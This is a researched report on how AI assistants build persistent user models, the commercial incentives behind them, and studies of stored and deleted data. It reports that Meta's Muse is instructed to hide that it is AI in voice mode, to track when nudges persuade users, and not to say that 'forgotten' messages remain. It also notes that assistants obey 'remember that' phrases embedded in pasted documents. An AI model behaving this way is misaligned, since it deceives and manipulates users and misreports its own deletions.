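# Commercial Incentives Behind Persistent User Models in Personalized AI Assistants

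## What is a persistent user model, and why do AI companies build them?

A persistent user model is all the information an AI assistant keeps about a person across conversations and uses to shape later answers or actions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's Muse all build one. For example, a woman asks an assistant in March to help her word an email to her manager, and mentions that she fears her department will not survive the year. In October she opens a new chat and asks how big a car loan she can afford, without mentioning her job. The assistant does the arithmetic, then recommends borrowing less than her salary would allow because her job may be at risk.

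She may welcome the advice, or she may have changed employers in June, which would mean the answer is based on a fear she no longer has. Either way, a company kept her remark for seven months and used it, and the company had its own reasons for building a product that does this.

### What the term covers

Rijo explains in *Agent memory* (2026) that the language model in an assistant reads the text in its context window for one request, produces an answer and keeps nothing. The context window is the text a model can take in at once. An assistant can follow a single chat because the application sends the earlier messages along with each new one, but the application stops sending them when the chat ends. For a remark from March to shape an answer in October, the company has to store it outside the model, in a text file or a database, and its software has to copy it back into the context window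 when it is needed.

A user model is separate from training data. A company trains a model on a vast body of text, and the result is the same for every customer, whereas a user model belongs to one account. But the contents of a user model can also become training data. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which introduced the feature, said that the company may use what people type, including memories, to improve its models for everyone, unless they switch this off. Team and Enterprise customers were exempt. So the woman's remark could be stored as a note on her account and also used to train a later model, and deleting the note would not remove the remark from the training data.

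The distinction between a persistent user model and a standing instruction is less clear. Most assistants let people write a standing instruction, a text that is included with every chat. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), which compared five assistants using their makers' help pages, reports that in September 2026 ChatGPT allowed 1,500 characters for this text on the free plan and 5,000 on paid plans. An instruction such as "I teach kindergarten, keep it short" has much the same effect as a stored note with the same content. The difference is that the user writes the instruction and knows what is in it, while most of a persistent user model is made by software that picks out what seems worth keeping, often while the user is thinking about something else.

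A persistent user model can include several kinds of information. A saved memory is a short written entry about the user, which the system stores automatically or at the user's request. Chat-history memory is information retrieved or summarized from past conversations, and it may not appear as a separate entry the user can see. Connected data means the email, files, photos, calendars or accounts that a user lets the assistant read. An inferred attribute is something the system concludes about the user that the user never stated.

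An example in Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) combines several of these. A user asks Meta AI, the company's chat assistant, for something to do with the family at the weekend. The assistant draws on the home location in the user's Facebook profile, recently watched short videos of country singers, and a memory that the user has a partner and two young children. It suggests tickets to a country music show at the local arena and a brunch reservation. The user had told the assistant about the children, but it inferred the taste for country music from viewing habits. That inference is probably right, though the user could have watched the same videos while looking for a present for someone else.

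### From interest profiles to personal agents

Companies kept records of this sort long before AI chatbots. Search engines and social networks logged what people searched for, clicked and watched, and condensed these logs into interest profiles. Google began selling ads based on such profiles in 2009. In January 2025, Meta said it was extending the personalization of its Facebook and Instagram feeds to Meta AI. Conversations with an assistant provide richer material than feed activity because people explain their reasons. Someone who lingers over kitchen videos in a feed might tell an assistant that they are redoing their kitchen to sell the house because of a divorce.

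OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small portion of its users on February 13, 2024. In one of its examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, later asks for help with a birthday card, and gets a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI opened the feature to free and paying users that September. The larger change came on April 10, 2025, when ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations as well as on saved entries. Plus and Pro subscribers got this version first, and free users got a lighter one from June 3. On the day of the April release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it pointed to "ai systems that get to know you over your life" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT*, 2025).

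Another update, Dreaming V3, followed on June 4, 2026. According to Neal's *ChatGPT Dreaming V3*, it works in the background, combining patterns from past conversations into a continuously updated model of the user. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, repeats OpenAI's example of an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore, which the software changes once July has passed to say that the user took the trip. Such an update would have spared the woman with the car loan an outdated warning only if she had mentioned her new job in a later chat.

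The other companies followed within about two years. Google gave paying Gemini subscribers a first memory feature in November 2024 and recall of past chats in February 2025, BGR reported. On March 13, 2025, it gave users the option to connect their Search history in most countries, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom (Citron, 2025, *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps*). In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, a US beta that links Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search for users who turn it on (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Microsoft announced memory for Copilot on April 4, 2025. Elon Musk's xAI released a beta version for its assistant Grok later that month, but not in the EU or the UK (MacRumors, 2025, *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats*).

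Anthropic launched automatic memory first for Team and Enterprise customers, on September 11, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025). Individual subscribers got it from October and free users on March 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. By September 2026, Vonk found some form of memory on the free plans of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the search assistant Perplexity. Several of these companies had previously limited memory to subscribers, but it was now close to standard, with more room or more connections for those who paid.

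Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, traces how the marketing of memory changed, from OpenAI's modest promise in 2024 that it saves people from repeating information to the claim by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner concedes that marketing copy does not show how the systems work and treats it as evidence of what companies think people want, which seems right. Still, the announcement containing Suleyman's line, Microsoft's *Your AI Companion*, also describes Copilot as "building a richer user profile" as it notes a person's preferences, and "user profile" is a familiar term in advertising.

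The personal agents of autumn 2026 act on what they store. Meta released Muse on September 8 for adults in the United States. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and pay. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that it will use details a person mentioned only once, for example by taking account of friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. OpenAI's Dots followed on September 29, at first only for paying ChatGPT users. The Japanese edition of the launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an always-on agent that can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that learns its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards of work. Anthropic opened a research preview of its agent, Claude Duet, to individual subscribers on October 21. A wrong entry in the user model does more harm with an agent than in a chat, because it can lead to a wrong purchase that somebody has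 to return rather than a bad sentence that the reader can ignore. Muse asks for approval before it buys anything or sends an email, which should catch some of these errors.

### Why companies store this information

The main reason companies give for storing information about users is better answers, since a person who doesn't have to explain herself again gets a useful reply sooner. Stored information also helps user retention, the share of users who keep using or paying for a service, because, as Vonk observes, the better an assistant knows people, the less they want to switch. It can help sell subscriptions. In June 2025, OpenAI gave free users only short-term continuity and reserved a longer-term understanding of the user for Plus and Pro subscribers. Stored information can also make advertising more valuable, because a company that knows what someone is likely to buy can choose a personalized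 ad, one based partly on stored information about that person. It can bring in commissions as well. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Finally, stored information can help improve the product, because companies can use conversations and memories to train the next model.

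The mix differs from company to company and can change fast. Meta built its business on advertising, yet it says that Muse carries no ads and that it does not share people's Muse conversations with its ad systems. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this is a policy, not a technical limit, at least until Meta ships its announced encrypted version, whose conversations even Meta could not read. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's existing apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

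### Engagement and reflective interests

All of these reasons are compatible with serving the user well. Whether a company does so depends on what it counts as success, and engagement is easy to confuse with users' reflective interests. Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, whatever they think of that use. Reflective interests are what people would endorse on consideration, as opposed to what they choose or click in the moment. If someone sits down to watch one episode of a series, watches four, and regrets it the next morning, the streaming service has gained engagement without serving the viewer's reflective interests.

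Suppose the woman with the car loan still has the job she was afraid of losing in March. After answering her question, the assistant could suggest that she update her CV this week, offer a draft, and end the conversation after ten minutes. Or it could keep asking about work and sympathizing for an hour, after which she would feel better but wouldn't have applied for any jobs. Both replies use the same stored remark. She might enjoy the second more, but if asked a few days later which she would rather have had, she would probably pick the first.

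People's reflective interests, meaning what they would still endorse after thinking it over, are not the same as being productive or spending less time with a machine. Someone may want company some evenings and still be glad of it days later. Someone who practices Spanish with an assistant for an hour a day may endorse every minute, in which case engagement matches their reflective interests. OpenAI assumed this match in April 2025 when it told users, "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." That is plausible for a note about how someone likes meeting summaries laid out, but doubtful for an hour of sympathy.

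The problem is worse because software counts minutes and return visits automatically, but companies can learn what users endorse only by asking them or letting them decide in advance. In July 2026, Anthropic added optional break reminders and quiet hours, which let a user decide in the afternoon when she wants to stop at night. Its release notes list these settings beside a monthly recap of each person's use that works only with memory switched on. But optional settings at one company are weak evidence about what is profitable across the industry.

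Whether a company earns more by increasing engagement or by serving users' reflective interests depends on its revenue model. A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether a user talks for ten minutes or an hour, and the hour costs the company more in computing, but a subscriber who rarely opens the app may cancel. An assistant funded by advertising can show another ad with every screen the user reads. One funded by commissions earns money only if the user buys the product, such as a car.

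## How does an assistant build and use a model of its user?

The woman in the car-loan example mentioned her fear for her department only as background to an email. For this aside to affect an answer in October, software had to pick it out, store it as a sentence, find it seven months later and copy it into the model's input. Assistants do this in several ways, which differ in how accurate the record is and how much of it the user can see.

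### Saved memories and the "bio" tool

Before the model reads her message, the application adds the company's instructions, her standing instruction if she has written one, the earlier messages in the chat, any stored information it has selected, and a list of tools. A tool is a program that the model can start by writing a message in a set format. ChatGPT has tools for generating images, running code and searching files, and a memory tool called "bio". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bio tool stores, updates and deletes entries.

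The model answers the woman with a draft of her email. It can also send the bio tool a sentence such as "User fears that her employer will close her department this year." The tool stores the sentence and returns the confirmation "model set context updated". To find such entries, Dash and colleagues searched for this phrase in the chat records of 80 people who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it for research. They then traced each match back to the message in which the model had called the tool, and to the user's message just before that.

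The model stores a paraphrase, which can overstate what the user said. Dash and colleagues give the example of an entry recording that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The woman was afraid of a reorganization, so her fear reflected her employer's situation as much as her. If the model had recorded a general anxiety about her career, it would have treated a bad spring at work as a character trait in later answers.

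Under OpenAI's rules, as Dash and colleagues summarize them, the model should save information that will be useful in later conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks. It should leave out trivial or short-lived facts, overly personal details, and sensitive data such as health or religion, unless the user asks for them. The woman's remark is a borderline case because it matters for many decisions about money but may be out of date within months.

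OpenAI's descriptions of saved memories differ on whether the user has to ask for them. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines them as details that people have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. *Memory in ChatGPT*, a longer help page from autumn 2026, also includes details that ChatGPT saves by itself because they seem useful. The second definition is closer to practice, since Dash and colleagues detected no explicit request behind 96% of the entries they examined.

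The model has to be selective because space is limited. Early research systems stored entire conversations, which took up more and more room and buried the useful parts in irrelevant ones. Later systems extract what seems worth storing and stay within a fixed storage limit. *Personalize-then-Store* (Yeonjun In, Wonjoong Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these systems for using the same standard to decide what to store for every user. Someone planning a honeymoon needs the assistant to remember travel details for months, while someone else asks about a trip only once.

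The researchers' remedy was a filter that skips sessions the user is unlikely to return to. To test it, they generated conversations for 20 invented users, averaging 54 sessions each over about 17 months, and specified in advance what a memory system should keep. They then measured how consistently each item stayed in memory for as long as the user would need it, which meant until a preference changed or at least until a project ended for decisions about that project. Memory systems kept substantially more of the important items when the researchers told the filter which sessions the user would return to, but the gains were small when the filter had to predict this from the user's history.

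Real people may be easier or harder to predict than these invented ones. But the woman's case suggests another problem with filtering by session. A request for help wording an email looks like a one-off, so the filter could skip the whole session and lose the remark about her department.

### Summaries of past conversations

Chat-history memory can draw on the remark in March even if the model didn't save it at the time. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, compares saved memories to a few notes taken during a conversation, with anything not written down being lost. OpenAI's alternative is dreaming, the background process that combines past conversations into one account of the user. At first it only supplemented saved memories, but the June 2026 version is OpenAI's new foundation for memory.

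Suppose that after writing to her manager in March, the woman asks ChatGPT in May how severance pay is taxed, and in June has it proofread a CV. Even if she never asks it to remember anything, the background process can combine these chats into a statement that she is preparing for a possible layoff. This is an inferred attribute, because she never said so. It is more useful for the question about the car loan than any one of the chats, but it is also easier to get wrong, since the CV might be her brother's.

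A combined account can also correct outdated entries, such as the one about the trip to Singapore. In OpenAI's example of an uncorrected entry, a user who is back home in California asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT lists restaurants in Singapore. A trip is relatively easy to handle because software can compare its end date with the calendar, but the woman's fear has no end date.

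OpenAI evaluates memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. For the first criterion, it gives the model questions that require a fact about the user and rewards answers that use the fact correctly. In an example about underwater photography, ChatGPT gives a general checklist of parts without memory, but with memory it names a flash trigger that fits the user's camera and housing. The second answer is plainly better, although OpenAI chose the example. The evaluation OpenAI describes mostly tests whether the model uses stored information correctly. Apart from explicit requests such as "don't bring up Stan again", OpenAI describes no test of whether the user would have preferred the assistant to leave out a correct memory. For example, a woman who asks about a loan while her teenage son is looking at the screen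 might well prefer that the assistant not mention her fear of losing her job.

Running such a process for every user is expensive. OpenAI cut the computing power it needed to serve free users by a factor of about five before offering them this version.

### Retrieval and the final answer

In October, the application has to select which stored information to give the model along with the question about the loan. It can include the whole record if it is short, but has to search a record that covers years of conversations.

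A common method is to convert each stored passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the new question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to it. For a question about a car loan, it will probably retrieve earlier chats about cars, interest rates and monthly budgets. The worry about the department is in a chat about an email, so it may rank too low for the software to retrieve it. Some research systems therefore organize entries into clusters, trees or graphs, as In and colleagues note. A graph could link her department to her income, and her income to anything she wants to buy on credit.

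A short summary included in every chat avoids the problem of search, but it also gives the model details that are irrelevant to the request. The model receives the note about a possible layoff when she asks about the loan, and also when she asks for a birthday cake recipe, where the note might lead it to suggest cheaper ingredients. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer. The company sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw on from past chats.

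The application copies the selected information into the model's context window. For example, the context might include a note that the user may lose her job this year, along with her question about how much she can borrow on her salary. The model processes both as text, so the note can influence the answer just as if she had typed it again. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may also use details such as a person's location or diet to write better web search queries. With the note about her job, a search for car loans could become a search for loans that allow the borrower to pause payments.

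### Connected data

An assistant connected to a user's data can use information the user never told it. Google's Personal Intelligence retrieves and combines details from the Google apps a user has linked to Gemini. When Josh Woodward of Google introduced it, he described standing in line at a tire shop without knowing the tire size for his minivan. Gemini found the specifications and suggested tires suited to the family road trips it saw in his photos. It also read the license plate number from a picture and identified the exact version of the van from his email.

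If the woman had connected her inbox, an email from the personnel department about "restructuring options" would have made her remark unnecessary. Access to the inbox gives the assistant more information, but some of it was written by other people, and some she kept for reasons the software has no record of. Woodward himself gave an example of the resulting errors. Gemini might see hundreds of photos from a golf course and infer that the user loves golf, when the user goes there because of a son who plays.

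Other companies offer similar connections. ChatGPT can use uploaded files and, depending on plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail. Meta's agent can reach email, calendar, payment, health and shopping apps and smart home devices, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Disconnecting an app stops future access, but OpenAI explains that in ChatGPT it does not delete past conversations that used material from the app. A sentence from the personnel department's email could therefore remain in a chat after the woman has disconnected her inbox.

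### Defaults and visibility

Companies tend to turn on memory of conversations by default and leave connections to other data off. When OpenAI extended chat-history memory to free users in June 2025, those outside Europe who already had memory enabled got it automatically, while users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to turn it on. Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default in August 2025, initially in selected countries. Its Personal Intelligence beta in the United States was off until the user chose which apps to connect.

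According to OpenAI's help page from autumn 2026, memory settings for personal accounts vary by plan, region and platform, with no single default given. The new memory system is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces with special regulatory protections, and OpenAI warns these customers not to enter protected health information when using it.

Users' view of what ChatGPT remembers has changed along with the technology. The list of saved memories showed separate entries, so the woman could have found and deleted the sentence about her department. The newer system shows a memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that may omit some of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI says a detail may be omitted because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for the summary, or comes from a source that ChatGPT does not display individually. A "Sources" view below an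 answer can show which past chat, file or email contributed to it, but may not show every factor either. Some users can switch back to the old list.

So the system that keeps its record more current also gives the user a less complete view of it. This is partly due to the design, because a statement drawn from forty conversations has no single source to display. That doesn't explain why some details are "unsuitable for the summary" but can still shape answers. Anthropic chose somewhat differently when it introduced automatic memory for Claude in September 2025, making the main record a summary that users can read and edit.

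### What the model infers without storing anything

An assistant can also adapt to a person even if the company has stored nothing about them. A language model learns to predict text written by millions of people, and it predicts better if it detects what kind of person is writing. The vocabulary in the woman's email to her manager gives clues to her age and education, and the hesitations give clues to her mood. As the model processes the email, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Some patterns in these numbers can correspond to characteristics of the writer.

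Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a simple program that they train on activations from conversations where they already know a fact about the user, such as education level. The probe learns how much weight to give each number in the activations. For a new conversation, it adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into the probability that the user went to college. If the probe is accurate on conversations it has not seen before, the activations must contain the information in a fairly accessible form.

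In an early demonstration, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on artificial conversations to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an openly available Llama 2 chat model from Meta. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers also pushed the activations toward a different kind of user, and the model's answers changed accordingly. They then built a dashboard that displayed these estimates during a conversation and let people adjust them. Participants in a small study valued seeing the estimates, and some used the controls to uncover biased answers.

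These results come from one model, now several generations old, and mood was not among the four characteristics studied. A probe for mood would work the same way, but researchers would need training conversations where they know how the writer felt, which is harder to establish than the writer's age.

Representations of this kind are not part of a persistent user model, because they disappear when the model finishes processing the conversation. Turning memory off does not prevent them, since the model forms them anew from whatever the user types. They can also become persistent if the model writes down what it has inferred. An assistant that has detected the woman's anxious tone might store "User is anxious about money", and that description would then remain in the record even in conversations where she is calm.

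### How Meta's Muse keeps its files

A personal agent can keep its user model in files that it rereads and revises as it works. Meta runs Muse on a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in Meta's cloud, for each user. The machine stores the user's data and many of Meta's instructions for the agent. Users can open these files, so outsiders know far more about Muse's methods than about those of most assistants.

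Harry Booth's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (TIME, October 6, 2026) is based on a reading of Muse's instructions. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) summarizes a similar report in WIRED, which used instructions that Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted. The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to do, but a language model does not follow all its instructions reliably. However, when TIME asked Meta about the processes it had found, a spokesperson did not dispute them.

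Suppose the woman makes her remark to Muse in late September 2026 and has connected her email. Every hour, Muse updates its pages on her and on the people who come up in her chats and in the messages and emails it has read, so her manager gets a page. According to Tech Times, such a page may be sparse at first and has six headings: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. The manager's job and home town would go under Facts, last year's resolved quarrel over vacation dates under History, and the threatened department under Open Threads. Under Strengthening, Muse suggests ways to improve the relationship, such as a topic for conversation or a date to remember.

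TIME found that Muse also records how people met, what they argue about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. If the manager has emailed the woman to complain about the finance director, Muse could note the conflict between the manager and the director. This could happen even if neither of them uses Muse, and neither would have reason to know about it.

Meta instructs Muse to rely on the evidence it has and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page. This sensible rule should keep Muse from making up facts like birthdays. It helps less with the judgments Meta also wants on these pages, such as how close two people are and what their relationship seems to need. A manager's terse email, for example, could mean that the manager dislikes the recipient or was in a hurry.

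Every night, Muse analyzes the day's conversations. Meta has instructed it to infer what users want, including goals they "have not said out loud". Muse might conclude from the woman's remark and a recruiter's email that she wants to leave the company. If this is correct, she may be glad to find a list of vacancies in the morning that she didn't ask for. If she is determined to stay and save her team, Muse has started working toward a goal that is not hers, and she can correct it only once she notices.

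Muse also keeps notes on how to get a response from the user. One example in the instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Knowing the woman's salary helps Muse work out what would be good for her, while a note about nudges makes her more likely to do whatever Muse suggests, whether or not it is good for her. She might be grateful for a late reminder to finish a job application, but the same timing might also make her more likely to buy a car she can't afford.

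Meta also tells Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user by picking up on inside jokes, memorable phrases and shared context. "You are not a chatbot," the instructions read. "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, Muse must never refer to itself as AI. Joshi felt that Meta is "trying to know you like a friend", which he found creepy, according to Tech Times, quoting WIRED.

Some of what Muse learns leaves the user's machine. Meta describes each machine as isolated from other people's agents, but TIME found an instruction according to which Muse agents on many machines "teach each other through shared lessons". The agents are supposed to remove names and other identifying information first. A lesson might be about when nudges are most persuasive. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company de-identifies what it learns and uses it to improve the product as a whole, and that individual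 machines do not share it directly with each other.

The two accounts are compatible. The woman's pages can stay on her machine while Meta receives a general observation drawn partly from her behavior, such as that people worried about their jobs respond to reminders late in the evening. Removing her name protects her from being recognized, but Meta can still use her behavior to learn how to influence other people in her position.

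Meta's broader defense is that users are in control. The spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters most to people, including information about others that they choose to share, and that each person decides how much access Muse gets. According to Meta, neither its advertising system nor other Muse agents receive the data. Users can also opt out of having their interactions used to train Meta's models. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs wrote, regarding the instructions, that the company wants people to be able to see the files Muse writes and explore how the system works. Users can ask Muse for a copy of its files. This is more open than offering only a summary page, and TIME's article depended on it. But it mainly benefits people who know the files exist, and TIME doubts that most users do.

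Meta also says that people can tell Muse to forget specific things. The woman might ask it to forget her remark once she has found a new job. But this does not necessarily erase the message in which she made the remark. According to the instructions that TIME read, Muse should not mention that the message may still be visible in the chat, or present this as "something Muse failed to erase". A user who relies on Muse's answer would not know that there was anything left to delete. Deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT also leaves the original conversation in place, but OpenAI explains this on its help page and tells users to delete the chat as well.

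## What do stored profiles reveal, and how much control do users have?

People who downloaded their ChatGPT data in early 2026 received their chats and the sentences the bio tool had stored about them. Two groups of researchers collected these files from volunteers and compared what the users typed with what ChatGPT stored. A third group entered made-up personal details into accounts with five assistants, deleted the details, and checked whether the assistants could still produce them.

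### What ChatGPT kept

Dash and colleagues recruited their 80 volunteers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. Nearly all lived in Europe or the United States, and almost three quarters were men. Sixty-five of the volunteers had saved memories in their files, 2,050 in total.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label these entries using definitions from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It marked 28% of them as personal data. That figure is probably too low, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, and nearly every entry in a named account fits that definition. GPT-4o marked 7% of the entries as special category data, which the law protects more strictly and which covers matters such as health, religion,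 politics and sexuality. Health was the most common kind, and 35% of participants had at least one entry about it.

OpenAI instructs the model not to store sensitive data unless the user asks, yet about 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive. The researchers found only 84 requests to remember anything, so even if every request had concerned something sensitive, ChatGPT would have stored about 60 sensitive entries that nobody asked for. These counts are rough because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on only 74% of the labels for personal and special category data, and the search for requests relied on words such as "remember" and "save". It would have missed a user who wrote "from now on, call me Ana".

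The study also looked for psychological information, meaning any reference to a person's emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs or other mental states. GPT-4o found some in 52% of entries, and it agreed with human annotators on this category 93% of the time. One entry records that a user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". But only 14% of the psychological entries contained an emotion, while nearly three quarters contained a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences. Knowing what users want helps ChatGPT answer their questions, and would also help a company sell them things.

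Most entries were faithful to what users had written. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing the user, 14% as following logically, and 9% as having weak support or none. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, for example, ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the 9% may be correct, since GPT-4o had no access to the files that users had uploaded. On average, 84% of an entry's words also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories, but this is weaker evidence because an entry can reuse someone's words and still get the meaning wrong.

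These ratings measure whether an entry matches what the user said, not whether it is still true, so an outdated note about the woman's department would pass.

### Health information in chats and memory

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied a larger group of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. Many people in these countries use a free chatbot because doctors are expensive or hard to reach. The researchers classified 179,057 conversations with Meta's Llama 3.3, an open model they could run without sending the data to another company. It found personal health information in 21% of them and rated 3.6% as high-risk, usually because the user had named a hospital or doctor or disclosed a stigmatized condition such as HIV or addiction. When the researchers checked 200 classifications by hand, 94%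 were correct.

The files of 766 users contained 7,051 memory entries. The researchers searched the messages before each entry for a request to save it, in four languages and allowing for misspellings, and found none for 95% of the entries. Dash and colleagues found nearly the same share, 96%, among mostly European and American users, so the pattern does not seem to depend on who is using ChatGPT.

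Other figures from the study are less reliable. Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of memory entries disclosed health information, but most of those entries gave only an age, gender or occupation. Llama scored 82% of all entries as containing no personal health data, so at most 18% had any. High-risk cases made up practically the same share of conversations (3.62%) and memory entries (3.63%), which does not support the researchers' argument that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest disclosures.

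The argument about time is more convincing. Someone asks about a cough one week in winter, and ChatGPT stores "User experiences a persistent dry cough", which makes a passing illness read like a chronic condition. That entry may sit beside the user's age, town and job. Each detail was harmless enough in its own chat, but together they can identify the user and reveal their medical history.

Both studies examined the older list of saved memories. By September 2026, ChatGPT showed a summary by default, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find memory entries in the data export. If the export no longer includes them, researchers can't repeat this kind of study on the new system, and users can't check the summary against the underlying record.

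### What users can see and delete

Outsiders who can't see the stored record can still question the assistant. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in June and July 2026 with free accounts at ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, such as an address, an income, an illness and a divorce. These personas mentioned the details in chats about everyday tasks, without asking the assistant to remember them.

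An assistant that correctly names pizza as a user's favorite food may have stored that detail or guessed it. To distinguish the two, the researchers chose rare but plausible details, such as an uncommon chronic illness in a young adult, and identity numbers without obvious patterns. They also gave the accounts different names from the personas. If an assistant named the illness in a new chat, it had almost certainly taken it from the account.

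The researchers then deleted the chats but left the memory in place. They looked at the memory page and asked the assistant what it remembered, first in general and then about each detail separately. Finally, they deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours, and asked again.

| Assistant | Details visible on the memory page | Details given in answer to specific questions | Specific questions that still revealed the detail after full deletion |
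|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 27% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 24% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 13% |

On average, the memory page showed 21 percentage points fewer details than specific questions did. Claude had no gap, which fits Anthropic's decision to make a readable summary the main record. With ChatGPT, the general question "What do you remember about me?" produced 26 details, while specific questions produced 59. A user would therefore have to know what to ask about, and even then the assistant may wrongly deny knowing it. Copilot denied knowing one persona's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it when the prompt was worded differently.

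The deletion results are troubling but harder to interpret. Companies acknowledge that deletions take time to spread through their systems, so some of these details may have disappeared after the 48 hours. Some are also easy to guess, such as whether someone drinks alcohol or lives with a partner. But ChatGPT still produced a history of ulcerative colitis and an approved H-1B work visa, which are hard to guess. Gemini produced no details when asked specific questions, but produced a few when the researchers used pressure or tricks. The exact percentages may not hold for other users because the researchers tested only two personas. Copilot's rate also fell from 24% to 2% when the researchers had supplied the details differently.

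People often paste an email or document into an assistant and ask for a summary, and the text may contain a phrase like "remember that". In tests, adding such phrases raised the share of details that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%, and the share that Claude stored from 31% to 47%. Claude stored no names, email addresses or phone numbers from ordinary chats, but it stored some of each from the pasted text. The assistants seem to have treated a phrase in a document as an instruction from the user.

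### True memories in the wrong setting

An accurate entry that the user can see and delete can still harm her if the assistant passes it to the wrong person. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, each setting has norms about who may share what with whom and on what terms, and breaking those norms violates privacy. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their illness with a specialist but not with their employer. The woman's fear for her department belongs in a conversation about her career, and she might want the assistant to consider it when she asks about a loan. She would not want it in a message to the car dealer.

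*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on this theory. It uses ten fictional people, with an average of 147 facts and about 46 tasks each, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. For each task, the model being tested received all the facts about the person, in the format ChatGPT used for its memories, and had to write the message. GPT-5 had already labeled which facts each message needed and which would be inappropriate. It labeled them in the roles of people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers counted only the cases where all three agreed.

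The messages contained true facts that the recipient had no reason to know. A loan application included how much weight the applicant had lost. A letter to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing license, and one to a company's benefits office included a divorce case number. Models usually chose the relevant area of life but not the relevant details within it. A student aid office, for instance, needs to know about a drop in income but not everything about a family's finances.

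Each model attempted every task five times, and the main score is the share of facts it disclosed inappropriately in at least one message. The score was 25% for GPT-5, 44% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B, an open Chinese model. GPT-4o scored best at 15%, but it included only 44% of the facts that the messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

This score is strict because small risks add up. If a model discloses a fact with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 5% risk becomes 23% after five attempts. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after forty. A user who checks a few messages may therefore find nothing wrong, even though an assistant that handles her correspondence for a year will probably disclose a fact inappropriately.

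Telling GPT-5 to be careful reduced inappropriate disclosures only by making it share less overall, including necessary facts. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced inappropriate disclosures with little downside. The test is limited because its people are fictional and the model sees every fact at once, whereas many products retrieve only some. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the published data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

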